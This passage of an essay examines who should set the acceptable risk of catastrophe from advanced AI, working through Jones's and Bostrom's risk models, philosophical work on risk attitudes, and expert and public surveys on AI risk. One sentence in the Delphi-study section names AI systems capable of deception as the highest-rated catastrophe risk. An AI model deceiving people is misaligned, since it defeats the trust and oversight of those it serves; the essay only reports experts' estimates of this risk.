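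The rest is arithmetic. If γ is 1, *ū* is 6, and people should stop when 6 + ln *c* = 10. Consumption has then grown by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1% a year is *e*^(−0.4), or 67%. If γ is 2, *ū* is 7, and people should stop when 7*c* − 1 = 10, after consumption has grown by only 57%. If γ is 3, the equation is 6.5*c*² − 0.5 = 10. These results agree with the ones Jones reports:

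| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The "years" are a simplification, since all the growth and all the danger in this model arrive at once. But three people could agree on every technical figure and on what a year of life is worth today, and still disagree about whether to accept a one in three chance of extinction or only one in fifty.

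The risk estimate matters as well. If the yearly risk is 2%, one more year costs 12% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so nobody should start, whatever their γ. The same is true of any risk above about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6). If engineers could show that the true risk was higher than that, they would settle the question for everyone who accepts Jones's other figures.

Below the line, disagreement about γ matters more as the technology gets safer. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the same formulas give 11 years of AI and a total risk of 5% if γ is 2, but 140 years and a total risk of 50% if γ is 1. Safer AI would raise the total risk that people with a γ of 1 choose to run, because they would use it for so much longer. In this model, better safety research would make the public's values more important to a panel's decision until the risk was close to zero.

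The six in the stopping rule also reflects what people want. It means that, on average, they value a year of life at six times their consumption. Someone who values it at twelve times her consumption should refuse the 1% risk from the start.

### A single gamble, and longer lives

In another model in Jones's paper, AI either kills everyone at the moment people adopt it or does no harm. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones calculates the highest one-time risk worth taking if AI only speeds up growth, and the highest if it also halves death rates, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

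| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can make a year of life better than *ū*. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the highest acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1% for a γ of 2 and 2.6% for a γ of 3. This limit doesn't apply to the benefit of extra years of life. If a person cares only about her own chance of dying, a cure for cancer can offset a danger from AI.

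Longer lives also make γ less important. The highest figure in the first column is about 18 times the lowest, but only about twice the lowest in the second. If AI would halve the death rate, a panel would learn less by asking people about their γ and more by asking medical researchers whether the forecast is sound.

However, the second column depends on other value judgments. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits. Someone who thinks human extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths would reject the 26.5% figure without disputing any forecast.

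The weight given to the future matters even more. Jones tests this in a version of his model where AI makes consumption infinite at once and γ is 3. When he discounts the future less, the highest acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if death rates stay the same, because extinction destroys more of what he values. If AI halves death rates, the highest acceptable risk instead rises from 27% to 91%, because the model adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time. Jones gives a simpler case in which doubling the length of life doubles the population, so a person who adds up welfare this way would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange. Many people who want to live longer would not think a larger population was worth that risk.

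### Is γ a fact or a choice?

If γ is a fact about people, economists might be able to measure it. Jones's model would then show that AI engineers shouldn't set the limit on risk alone, but part of the job would go to economists, who are also experts.

Economists can learn something about γ from how people choose among gambles with their own money, but those choices reflect both how much people value each outcome and how they feel about taking chances. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble loses her 1.8 years on average, slightly less than the certain loss. Even if she values all her years equally, she could reasonably choose the certain loss to avoid the chance of losing 18. The standard theory can represent her choice only by assigning less utility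 to each extra year, as if she valued later years less. A γ measured from gambles can likewise mix how much people value outcomes with how they feel about taking chances.

An economist using the measurements then has to decide which part should count. Thoma describes two methods of cost-benefit analysis. One follows people's own preferences among the gambles a policy would expose them to. The other measures how much people value each possible result and averages those values, weighted by probability, regardless of people's attitudes to risk. Health economists often use the second method. Choosing between the two methods is a moral question about how far to respect those attitudes, and better measurement wouldn't answer it.

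Estimates of γ are also least reliable at the consumption levels where γ matters most. In Jones's example, a γ of 1 implies a 55-fold rise in consumption, roughly the present gap between the United States and the poorest countries. Nobody has shown by their choices how they would value consumption at 55 times the American average, so an economist has to assume that the pattern she observes at ordinary incomes continues that far.

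Jones makes a moral judgment when he narrows the range. If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. "This strikes me as unappealing," he writes, adding that his reaction fits a large economic literature that uses values above 1. The reaction is sensible, but it doesn't require expertise. In later work, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life, but kept the curvature fixed at 2. The best amount to spend on AI safety averaged about 8% of national income. On the slide about the 33% gamble, he wonders whether entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than other people. If they are, letting the heads of AI companies set the limit would raise it, even if their technical estimates were perfect.

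So γ is partly a measurable fact about each person and partly a moral choice about which γ to apply to everybody. This only partly supports the shoe argument. Skill in machine learning doesn't help anyone work out what γ is, and the evidence has to come from the people affected. But they can supply it as research subjects by saying which gambles they would take, even if they don't understand γ. That is a reason to ask them rather than to let them decide. Economists have no special knowledge of the moral choice, but nobody can derive it from knowledge of their own life either, so the case for letting the public make it needs a different argument.

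### How age, illness and poverty change the answer

People with the same γ can also want different amounts of risk because their circumstances differ. Suppose everyone's γ is 2, so that a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times a person's own consumption, where *c* is that consumption as a multiple of the American average. A woman who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times her consumption. A 1% risk then costs her 13% of a year's consumption, more than the 10% she would gain, so she should refuse AI from the start. A woman who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her consumption, so she should want about 11 years of AI, at a total extinction risk of about 11%.

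Jones notes that the poor would be more willing to take such gambles. But his model assumes the same growth for everyone. If AI raised the poorer woman's consumption by only 2% a year, the 1% risk would outweigh her gain, and she should refuse too. She may know better than an economist whether the gains from new technology usually reach people like her.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now rather than never raises their average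 remaining lifespan when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

This figure depends on counting 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore adds a curvature for years of life, which he also calls γ, and uses a value of 0.26 from health economics research. In the simple choice, that lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%. As in Jones's model, changing only the values changes the limit a lot.

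In Bostrom's fuller models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and research is slow. In many versions, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system.

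The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would cut this to 5%. If the launch happens today, a student and her great-grandmother each have an 80% chance of living to enjoy the results. If it happens in ten years, the student, who has a 1% chance of dying in the meantime, has a 94% chance, while her great-grandmother, who has a 60% chance of dying in the meantime, has a 38% chance. If people care only about reaching that world, anyone with more than about a 16% chance of dying within ten years should want to launch now, whether the cause is old age or an incurable disease at 30.

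Poverty has a similar effect, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose. Suppose a launch would add only 20 years to the usual 40. Someone who expects life afterwards to be as good as it is now should accept a risk of up to 33%, and someone who expects it to be twice as good should accept up to 67%. For these reasons, Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. He also considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, which would mean that the young have the most to lose and the launch should come considerably later. He rejects this view, partly because many very old patients place a high value on staying alive.

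But these calculations are of people's interests, which may differ from their preferences. Bostrom acknowledges that an old woman might want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, or might care about generations not yet born. The great-grandmother might well tell the panel to wait, even against her calculated interests. A panel that knew only her age and medical history would then get her answer wrong, as one would expect from the shoe argument.

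Critics have objected to the whole exercise. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and sees a real possibility that AI will kill him before he turns 65. One commenter on the forum version of the paper complained that it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and has "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's standpoint as the correct one, but that it may form part of a better view. The criticism is fair when applied to the 97% figure. The conflict between the student and her great-grandmother is harder to dismiss, since it would arise under any plan that trades time for safety.

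### Choosing for people who disagree about risk

Even if everyone could state exactly how much risk they would accept, a powerful AI system would still expose them all to the same danger, so somebody would have to choose one limit for everyone.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts with an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder. As far as you know, he is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will do nothing for a spasm and will slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him if you don't know how he feels about risk, and choose as he would if you do.

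Buchak treats attitudes to risk as separate from how much people value each outcome. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of raising a man's well-being from 50 to 60 and a 10% chance of reducing it to 0. His average well-being would be 54, so he would accept if he went by averages. On Buchak's theory, he may rationally give less weight to benefits that he might not receive. If he squares their probability, a 90% chance counts as 81%, and the project is worth 48.6 to him. That is less than the 50 he already has, so he should refuse. A panel could therefore know exactly how good each outcome would be for him without knowing whether he would accept.

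When people's attitudes to risk are unknown, Buchak recommends using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She also thinks that a majority's willingness to take a risk doesn't settle the matter. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for a stranger. But if most people would accept the risk of heat and a sizeable minority would not, she would still choose ice. Applied to AI, this counts against both a panel that imposes its own risk tolerance on everyone and a public vote that lets 60% of people expose the other 40% to a danger they would refuse.

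But her rule is hard to apply to AI, because AI may have no equivalent of ice. For the student, waiting ten years is the cautious choice, but her great-grandmother will probably die while she waits. Philosophers even disagree about whether caution favours preventing human extinction. Some have argued that caution weakens the case for preventing it, because a long human future could go very badly. Mogensen objects to this argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Buchak also admits that no precise line separates reasonable from unreasonable caution, so whoever draws that line for AI will have a large part in setting the limit.

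Not everyone accepts that people choosing for others must follow those others' known attitudes. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more careful on other people's behalf than they would be for themselves. Thoma also cites a review of experiments in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for those others. A well-meaning expert panel could therefore learn the public's tolerance for risk accurately and still not act on it.

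The philosopher Simon Blessenohl has argued, as summarised in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel 2022), that when people have different attitudes to risk, the option everybody prefers is sometimes certain to turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose Anna hates gambling and Ben loves it, and a government has two plans for an AI system that is equally likely to work or fail. The numbers in the table are units of well-being.

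| | System works | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Anna 4, Ben 10 | Anna 4, Ben 0 |
| Plan 2 | Anna 10, Ben 5 | Anna 0, Ben 5 |

Anna prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, and Ben prefers that same chance to a certain 5, so both want Plan 1. But under either plan, one person gets 10 if the system works and nothing if it fails. The other gets 4 under Plan 1 and 5 under Plan 2, whether or not the system works. Anyone who cares equally about Anna and Ben can therefore tell in advance that Plan 2 will turn out better. The government must either overrule them both or choose a plan that it knows will have the worse result.

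In *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (2024), Cibinel argues that any theory that respects people's attitudes to risk either neglects their welfare in an important way or favours some people over others because of those attitudes, even when no risk is involved. He proposes to escape this dilemma by looking at the complaints each person could make about a decision. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (2020), Hayashi starts from two modest requirements: society should become more cautious when its members do, and it should prefer whatever everyone prefers. He proves that, as long as people's rankings of risk-free outcomes stay the same, society must copy one individual's attitude to risk, but the proof doesn't show who that individual should be.

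People can know exactly how much risk they would accept without knowing which limit should apply to everyone. Jones's single gamble shows how much the method of combining their answers can matter. Suppose three people have a γ of 1.01, 2 and 3, so that the highest risks they would accept are 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%. The business ethicist Tobey Scharding has proposed judging public risks by the average attitude in the population. A crude version of that would average the three limits to get about 14%, which would approve a project with a 10% risk of extinction that two of the three would refuse. A majority vote would approve a project with a 3% risk against the third person's wishes. If each person had a veto, the third could block that project, and the other two would lose benefits they thought worth the danger.

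## Surveys of experts and the public on AI risk

Expert rule would matter much less if experts wanted the same limit on AI risk as everyone else. Surveys usually find that the two groups have different opinions about AI, but people can disagree about how large a risk is or about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two parents object to an AI tutor at their children's school. One thinks it will give dangerous advice to 1 child in 50, and she would drop her objection if an engineer convinced her that the figure was 1 in 5,000. The other already accepts that figure and still thinks the risk is too high to take for help with fractions.

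The first parent disputes the engineer's risk estimate, whereas the second tolerates less risk. Only a difference in risk tolerance directly supports the objection to expert rule. A survey that only asks people whether they are worried about AI can't be used to distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

### A German comparison

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, tried to separate the two. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Each person read 15 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. The statements ranged from AI driving cars by itself to AI destroying humanity. For each one, people marked on six-point scales how likely it was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how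 useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to +1, which gave these averages:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Risky | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Useful | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Positive overall | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did, saw it as less risky and more useful, and disliked the prospect less. The researchers describe the differences as generally small.

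They then looked at how people's ratings of risk and usefulness went together with their overall judgment. For each group they calculated the equation that best predicts a person's average overall judgment from his or her average ratings:

Experts: overall = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × usefulness

Public: overall = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × usefulness

Usefulness has 3.19 times the weight of risk in the experts' equation (0.623 divided by 0.195), compared with 1.95 times in the public's. This seems to support the objection, because it suggests that experts would give less weight to a danger than the public would, even if the two groups agreed on its size.

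### Different ratings or different weights

However, the different weights explain very little of the average gap in overall judgment. Brauner and colleagues did not calculate how much they explain, but anyone can do so from their published tables, by putting one group's ratings into the other group's equation. With the public's average ratings (0.347 for risk and −0.052 for usefulness), the experts' equation gives −0.101 − 0.068 − 0.032, or about −0.20. The public's actual average was −0.197. The full set of results is:

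| | Experts' ratings | Public's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' equation | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Public's equation | 0.00 | −0.20 |

An expert who saw as much risk and as little use in AI as the average member of the public would therefore dislike it just as much. A member of the public who shared the experts' ratings would like AI slightly more than the experts do, because the public's equation has a higher baseline and gives more weight to usefulness, which together more than offset its greater weight on risk. Replacing the experts' two weights with the public's, while keeping the experts' baseline, lowers their score by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on whose ratings one uses. Replacing the experts' ratings with the public's lowers it by at least 0.16.

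The weights would matter more for a very dangerous technology. If both groups gave a development the highest possible risk rating and a neutral rating for usefulness, the equations would predict −0.30 for the experts and −0.40 for the public. This is a rough guide, since the equations compare people's averages over 15 statements and don't show how anyone weighs a single one. The ratio of 3.19 is also imprecise because there were only 119 experts. The margin of error on their risk weight would by itself allow a ratio between about 2 and 8.

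In the same survey, experts and the public also agreed more about which developments would be good than about which ones would happen. The correlation between the two groups' overall judgments of the 71 statements was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement about which developments are better and which are worse. The correlation between their predictions was 0.73.

### Values inside the ratings

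This doesn't prove that experts and the public have the same values, because the ratings may also reflect values. Calling something useful partly means saying whom it should be useful to. Both groups thought it fairly likely that AI will destroy many jobs, the experts more so, and they gave this almost the same risk rating (0.46 for the experts and 0.49 for the public). Yet the experts rated it as slightly useful, at 0.13, and the public as slightly useless, at −0.14. Overall, the experts were close to neutral at 0.03 and the public was clearly negative at −0.34. An economist might call mass job losses useful because the same work then costs less. A warehouse worker probably wouldn't, and neither would be making a factual mistake. The calculation above would count their disagreement as a difference in ratings, although it is about a distributive trade-off.

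The risk ratings also reflect people's circumstances. They show how much danger people saw for themselves. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely tracked the answers about personal risk. On the statement that AI threatens "my professional future", the experts' average risk rating was −0.13 and the public's was 0.15. Both groups could be right, since an AI researcher probably has less to fear for her job than a translator. The shoe argument predicts this kind of difference. Some of the experts' apparently greater calm about AI may therefore be an accurate report of their own prospects.

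For other statements, a factual disagreement seems more likely. The experts rated the risk of self-driving cars at −0.11, and the public rated it at 0.36. Crash records could in principle resolve much of that disagreement.

It is also hard to know what people meant by "risk". The experts gave a higher risk rating to AI knowing everything about them (0.74) than to AI destroying humanity (0.31). They can't have thought losing their privacy was worse than dying, so they probably rated extinction lower because they thought it very unlikely. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a better-designed survey from October 2023, in which experts and American voters rated the likelihood of each of 18 dangers separately from the severity of its impact.

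In the German survey, the public's overall judgment of AI destroying humanity averaged −0.43 on a scale where −1 is the worst possible, and the experts' averaged −0.81. The public's average is odd, because few Germans can really think extinction is only moderately bad. Many of them probably answered quickly or misread the question, which pulled the average towards the middle. Half of the public respondents finished the survey in less than 9.8 minutes, which leaves under eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. The researchers accept that they measured emotional first reactions and not considered judgments.

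The experts were an unusual group too. The researchers contacted about 450 people, found through their own networks and lists of recent authors, and used answers from 119. Of these, 62 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, not as experts. The median age of the 119 was about 36, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 were men. Some of the gap between the experts and the public may therefore come from age or sex rather than knowledge of AI.

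### Are lay judgments of risk values or mistakes?

Psychologists and lawyers had argued about what such ratings mean long before anyone asked about AI. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, and professional risk assessors put it twentieth. The League members were worried about the chance of a disaster, even though they estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list.

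Slovic concluded that experts and the public often mean different things by "risk". Experts mostly mean expected deaths. Other people also care whether a danger is new, whether they chose it, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many people at once or harm future generations. He thought these concerns were legitimate and that experts usually left them out. If he is right, a survey can find that the public sees more risk in AI than experts do because the two groups define risk differently, and teaching people more about AI will not close that gap.

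The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagreed in a 2002 review of Slovic's work. He accepted that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, but he thought that most of the gap came from ordinary errors. People judge a danger to be likely if they can easily remember an example. They also tend to ignore the benefits of things that frighten them. And when a bad outcome is vivid enough, they hardly notice how improbable it is, an error Sunstein called probability neglect. He cited an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 if it was 99%. Human extinction is far more vivid than an electric shock, so someone who says that a 1% risk of it is intolerable might well say the same about a risk of 1 in a million.

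Brauner and colleagues found one pattern that fits Sunstein's account. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less use in it (a correlation of −0.64). The two judgments need not conflict, since many powerful technologies are both useful and dangerous, but we would expect this pattern if people form a general feeling about AI and then answer both questions from it. Experts showed the same pattern more weakly (−0.30).

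In 2006 Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, replied to Sunstein with Slovic and two other colleagues. They argued that people tend to believe whatever facts about a danger suit their idea of a good society. The same chemical tends to seem harmless to someone who dislikes government interference in business and dangerous to someone who distrusts big companies. In their view, officials who treat such beliefs as simple mistakes override the values behind them without discussing those values. Sunstein answered that a factual error is still an error, whatever led people to it.

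American opinion on AI partly fits the pattern Kahan would predict. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in a CBS News poll of September 2026, 68% of Democrats wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, compared with 41% of Republicans. But in three other polls it describes, between 54% and 59% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, so the parties are less divided on AI than on many environmental dangers. Ignorance doesn't neatly explain the disagreement either, since Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in it, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

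Sunstein and Kahan could both be right about the same person. Suppose a man opposes a new AI model because he thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster, and he thinks so mainly because he resents the power of a few rich companies. A panel of experts has no reason to use his estimate, but it should take his resentment seriously, because who gains power from AI is a proper subject for politics. A survey that records only his estimate, or only that he is "very concerned", misses his objection to the companies' power, which is the part he is entitled to a say in. An interviewer could look for that objection by asking whether he would still oppose the model if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000.

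### Whom experts consider vulnerable and responsible

The German experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, but other groups of experts see a great deal. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from many countries in late 2025. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI over three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give their estimates and reasons anonymously, read each other's, and can then revise their own. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The experts still put five risks above 10% when they assumed practical safeguards.

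These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which, like the definition of a pandemic, contains a value judgment. The definition included more than 1 million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial loss. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones used, a million deaths are as bad as a $10 trillion loss, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues admit that their categories may not match, and say that a permanent dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

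The estimates may also be too high taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks overlap a lot, so the experts needn't believe the total is that high. But they rated each risk separately, which can easily produce a total they would reject if they saw it. The researchers describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as tested frequencies.

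The experts thought users of AI systems and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because others will suffer the consequences. Critics of expert rule can use this finding, since it comes from experts. Mill made a similar point about Parliament and the working classes.

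Still, the experts did not say that the public should decide. The researchers defined responsibility by who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. By that definition, an airline is responsible for flight safety and its passengers are not. Passengers might still reasonably want a say in how safe the plane must be, but the study did not ask whether people exposed to AI risks should have that kind of say. The study also had no public sample, so it can't show whether ordinary people would have named the same risks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it had no influence on the results.

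### What Australians say they would give up

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who also worked on the Delphi study, has put more direct questions to the public. In 2025 he and his colleagues ran the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, or SARA, with 933 Australians. Some of its questions asked people to trade safety against something they might want. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results that bear on how much risk people would accept:

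- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers don't give a single threshold for the AI risk the public would accept. The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, according to Noetel, so a 1% risk is 300,000 times higher. If 94% of people want AI to be as safe as flying, and the half who wouldn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, then at least 44% hold both views. These people can't have one fixed limit that they apply to all AI.

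The respondents aren't necessarily confused. Risk tolerance depends on the benefit, and a woman who expects her chatbot to be as safe as an aeroplane might accept a much larger risk to stop climate change. The answer about the ten-year delay fits almost any risk threshold. Someone who would never accept more than 1 in 30 million would still choose a 0.5% risk over a 5% risk because it is safer, and so would someone whose limit was 1%. But the answer does show that most respondents thought the drop of 4.5 percentage points was worth more than ten years of whatever advanced AI would bring them.

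The refusals are more surprising. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and that the catastrophe would kill her. A 1% risk would shorten her life by 0.4 years on average, while the offer would add 20. Jones's model implies that even a very cautious person, with a γ of 3, should accept a 26.5% risk in return for faster growth and half the usual death rate. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. They may have been thinking of their children, or of all the people who would never be born. They may also have doubted that anyone could deliver what was offered, or reacted to the word "catastrophe" without much attention to the 1%, as Sunstein would suspect. A refusal alone doesn't show whether someone acted out of concern for other people, which Jones's main calculation leaves out, or made the mistake of neglecting the probability.

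### The claim that AI is 4,000 times too risky

Noetel also compares the aviation standard with forecasts of AI risk. He writes that commercial flying causes about 150 deaths a year, that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier, and that AI experts consider it 30,000 times riskier. He likens the lower figure to five large airliners crashing every day, and says Australians "currently face" that level of risk.

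The comparison mixes units. The aviation figures are a risk per flight and a number of deaths per year, while the AI figures are forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, which range from 2% to 12%. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, so the figure of 4,000 must come from deaths per year. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or 45 million over 75 years. A 2% chance of catastrophe leads to an average of 45 million deaths only if the catastrophe would kill about 2.25 billion people. The result therefore depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill, and Noetel doesn't state that assumption in the article.

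Other units are just as reasonable and give different answers. A man who takes four flights a year for 75 years runs a total risk of death of about 1 in 100,000. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 2,000 times higher than that. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, his own risk is 200 times higher. AI is still riskier than flying in both cases. Even the 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe that the sceptical forecasters gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would be 120 times his lifetime risk from flying, if it meant the death of everyone. The number 4,000 therefore has little meaning, but Noetel's broad conclusion holds for anyone who accepts the forecasts.

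The AI forecasts are less reliable than the air-crash figures they are compared with, because investigators count crash deaths, while the forecasts are opinions about something that has never happened. The comparison with daily crashes also treats a small chance of billions of deaths as a steady yearly toll. People can reasonably think one worse than the other even if the average number of deaths is the same, as with Dahl's two nuclear strategies.

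It also isn't clear that 94% of Australians want a risk of 1 in 30 million. Few people know that figure. People know that flying is very safe and that somebody checks the planes, and they may have meant that AI should be similarly safe and checked. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person, which is slightly below the level that British regulators would call unacceptable for a nuclear plant's neighbours. A large majority might have supported that standard too if the survey had offered the nuclear comparison instead of the aviation one.

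### Who should decide

A September 2026 poll asked 1,502 registered American voters more directly who should control AI. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI.

The poll was conducted for a new organisation with an interest in the result. Alex Bores, who launched it, is a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI and then lost a race for Congress in which an industry-backed group spent more than $7.6 million against him. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the organisation, a nonprofit called Who Decides, has raised $10 million and works with advocacy groups in 11 battleground states. The sponsor's interest doesn't make the answers false, but few voters of either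 party would choose billionaires over the public. That comparison also doesn't measure support for expert rule, because it leaves out a disinterested panel.

Much of the other polling has the same gap. In the Australian survey, only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe, and 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. People who give those answers want somebody to restrain the companies, which an expert panel with a veto could do. The October 2023 survey of Americans and experts let people choose technology companies, national governments, or international treaties and organisations to manage AI risk, but not the public or an independent panel of experts. Fox News ran a headline on a poll of its own saying that voters want to go slow on AI but don't know who should steer.

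Voters also seem to care less about AI than about other issues. It came last of the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation. People can sincerely want a say in a decision without wanting to spend much time on it. Gioino suggests that this may hurt Bores's own cause, and compares it to gun control. Most Americans have wanted stricter gun laws for decades, but Congress has rarely acted.

### How far to trust answers to hypothetical questions

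The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In the five American polls that Hendrix collected from 2026, the share who said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%. The results differ partly because one poll is from January and two covered only registered voters. But Quinnipiac University and AP-NORC both surveyed American adults in the last week of September. AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, and 64% said yes. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of the two. That condition makes a slowdown sound temporary and sensible, and a CBS News poll that left it out a week earlier got 55%.

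None of these questions mentioned what people would lose from a slowdown. In an online discussion of an earlier edition of the Australian survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, someone who had worked on it wrote that they didn't know whether respondents would have answered differently if told what they would lose under each policy. The 2025 edition did describe some losses, and most respondents still chose safety, which is better evidence than a question about worry. But respondents give up nothing by saying they would wait ten years. A man with a slow cancer and a good chance that AI would speed up a cure might say in a survey that he would wait, then vote against a delay.

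Economists have tested whether people overstate what they would pay for ordinary goods by asking some people for a hypothetical amount and having others actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies in 2005 and found that the hypothetical amounts were typically about a third higher than the real ones. Researchers cannot collect real payments to prevent human extinction, so they cannot use this test to find out whether people exaggerate how much they would give up for safety from AI.

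Hypothetical questions can still show which way most people lean and whether that is changing. For example, 64% of Australians now say that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 12 points more than in 2024, according to Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*. Since the question was the same, wording can't explain the rise. Hypothetical questions can also reveal a consideration that experts have left out, such as a refusal to gamble with other people's children. But they can't give a panel a number, such as 0.5%, to write into a rule.

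Researchers can test whether people take account of the numbers in a survey question by varying them. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Groups told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at stake offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The Australian researchers could tell some people that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and others that the delay would cut it only to 4.9%. If about 80% of both groups supported the delay, their answers would show that they want safety, but not how large a reduction in risk they think would justify waiting ten years.

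## Studies of how well people know their own interests

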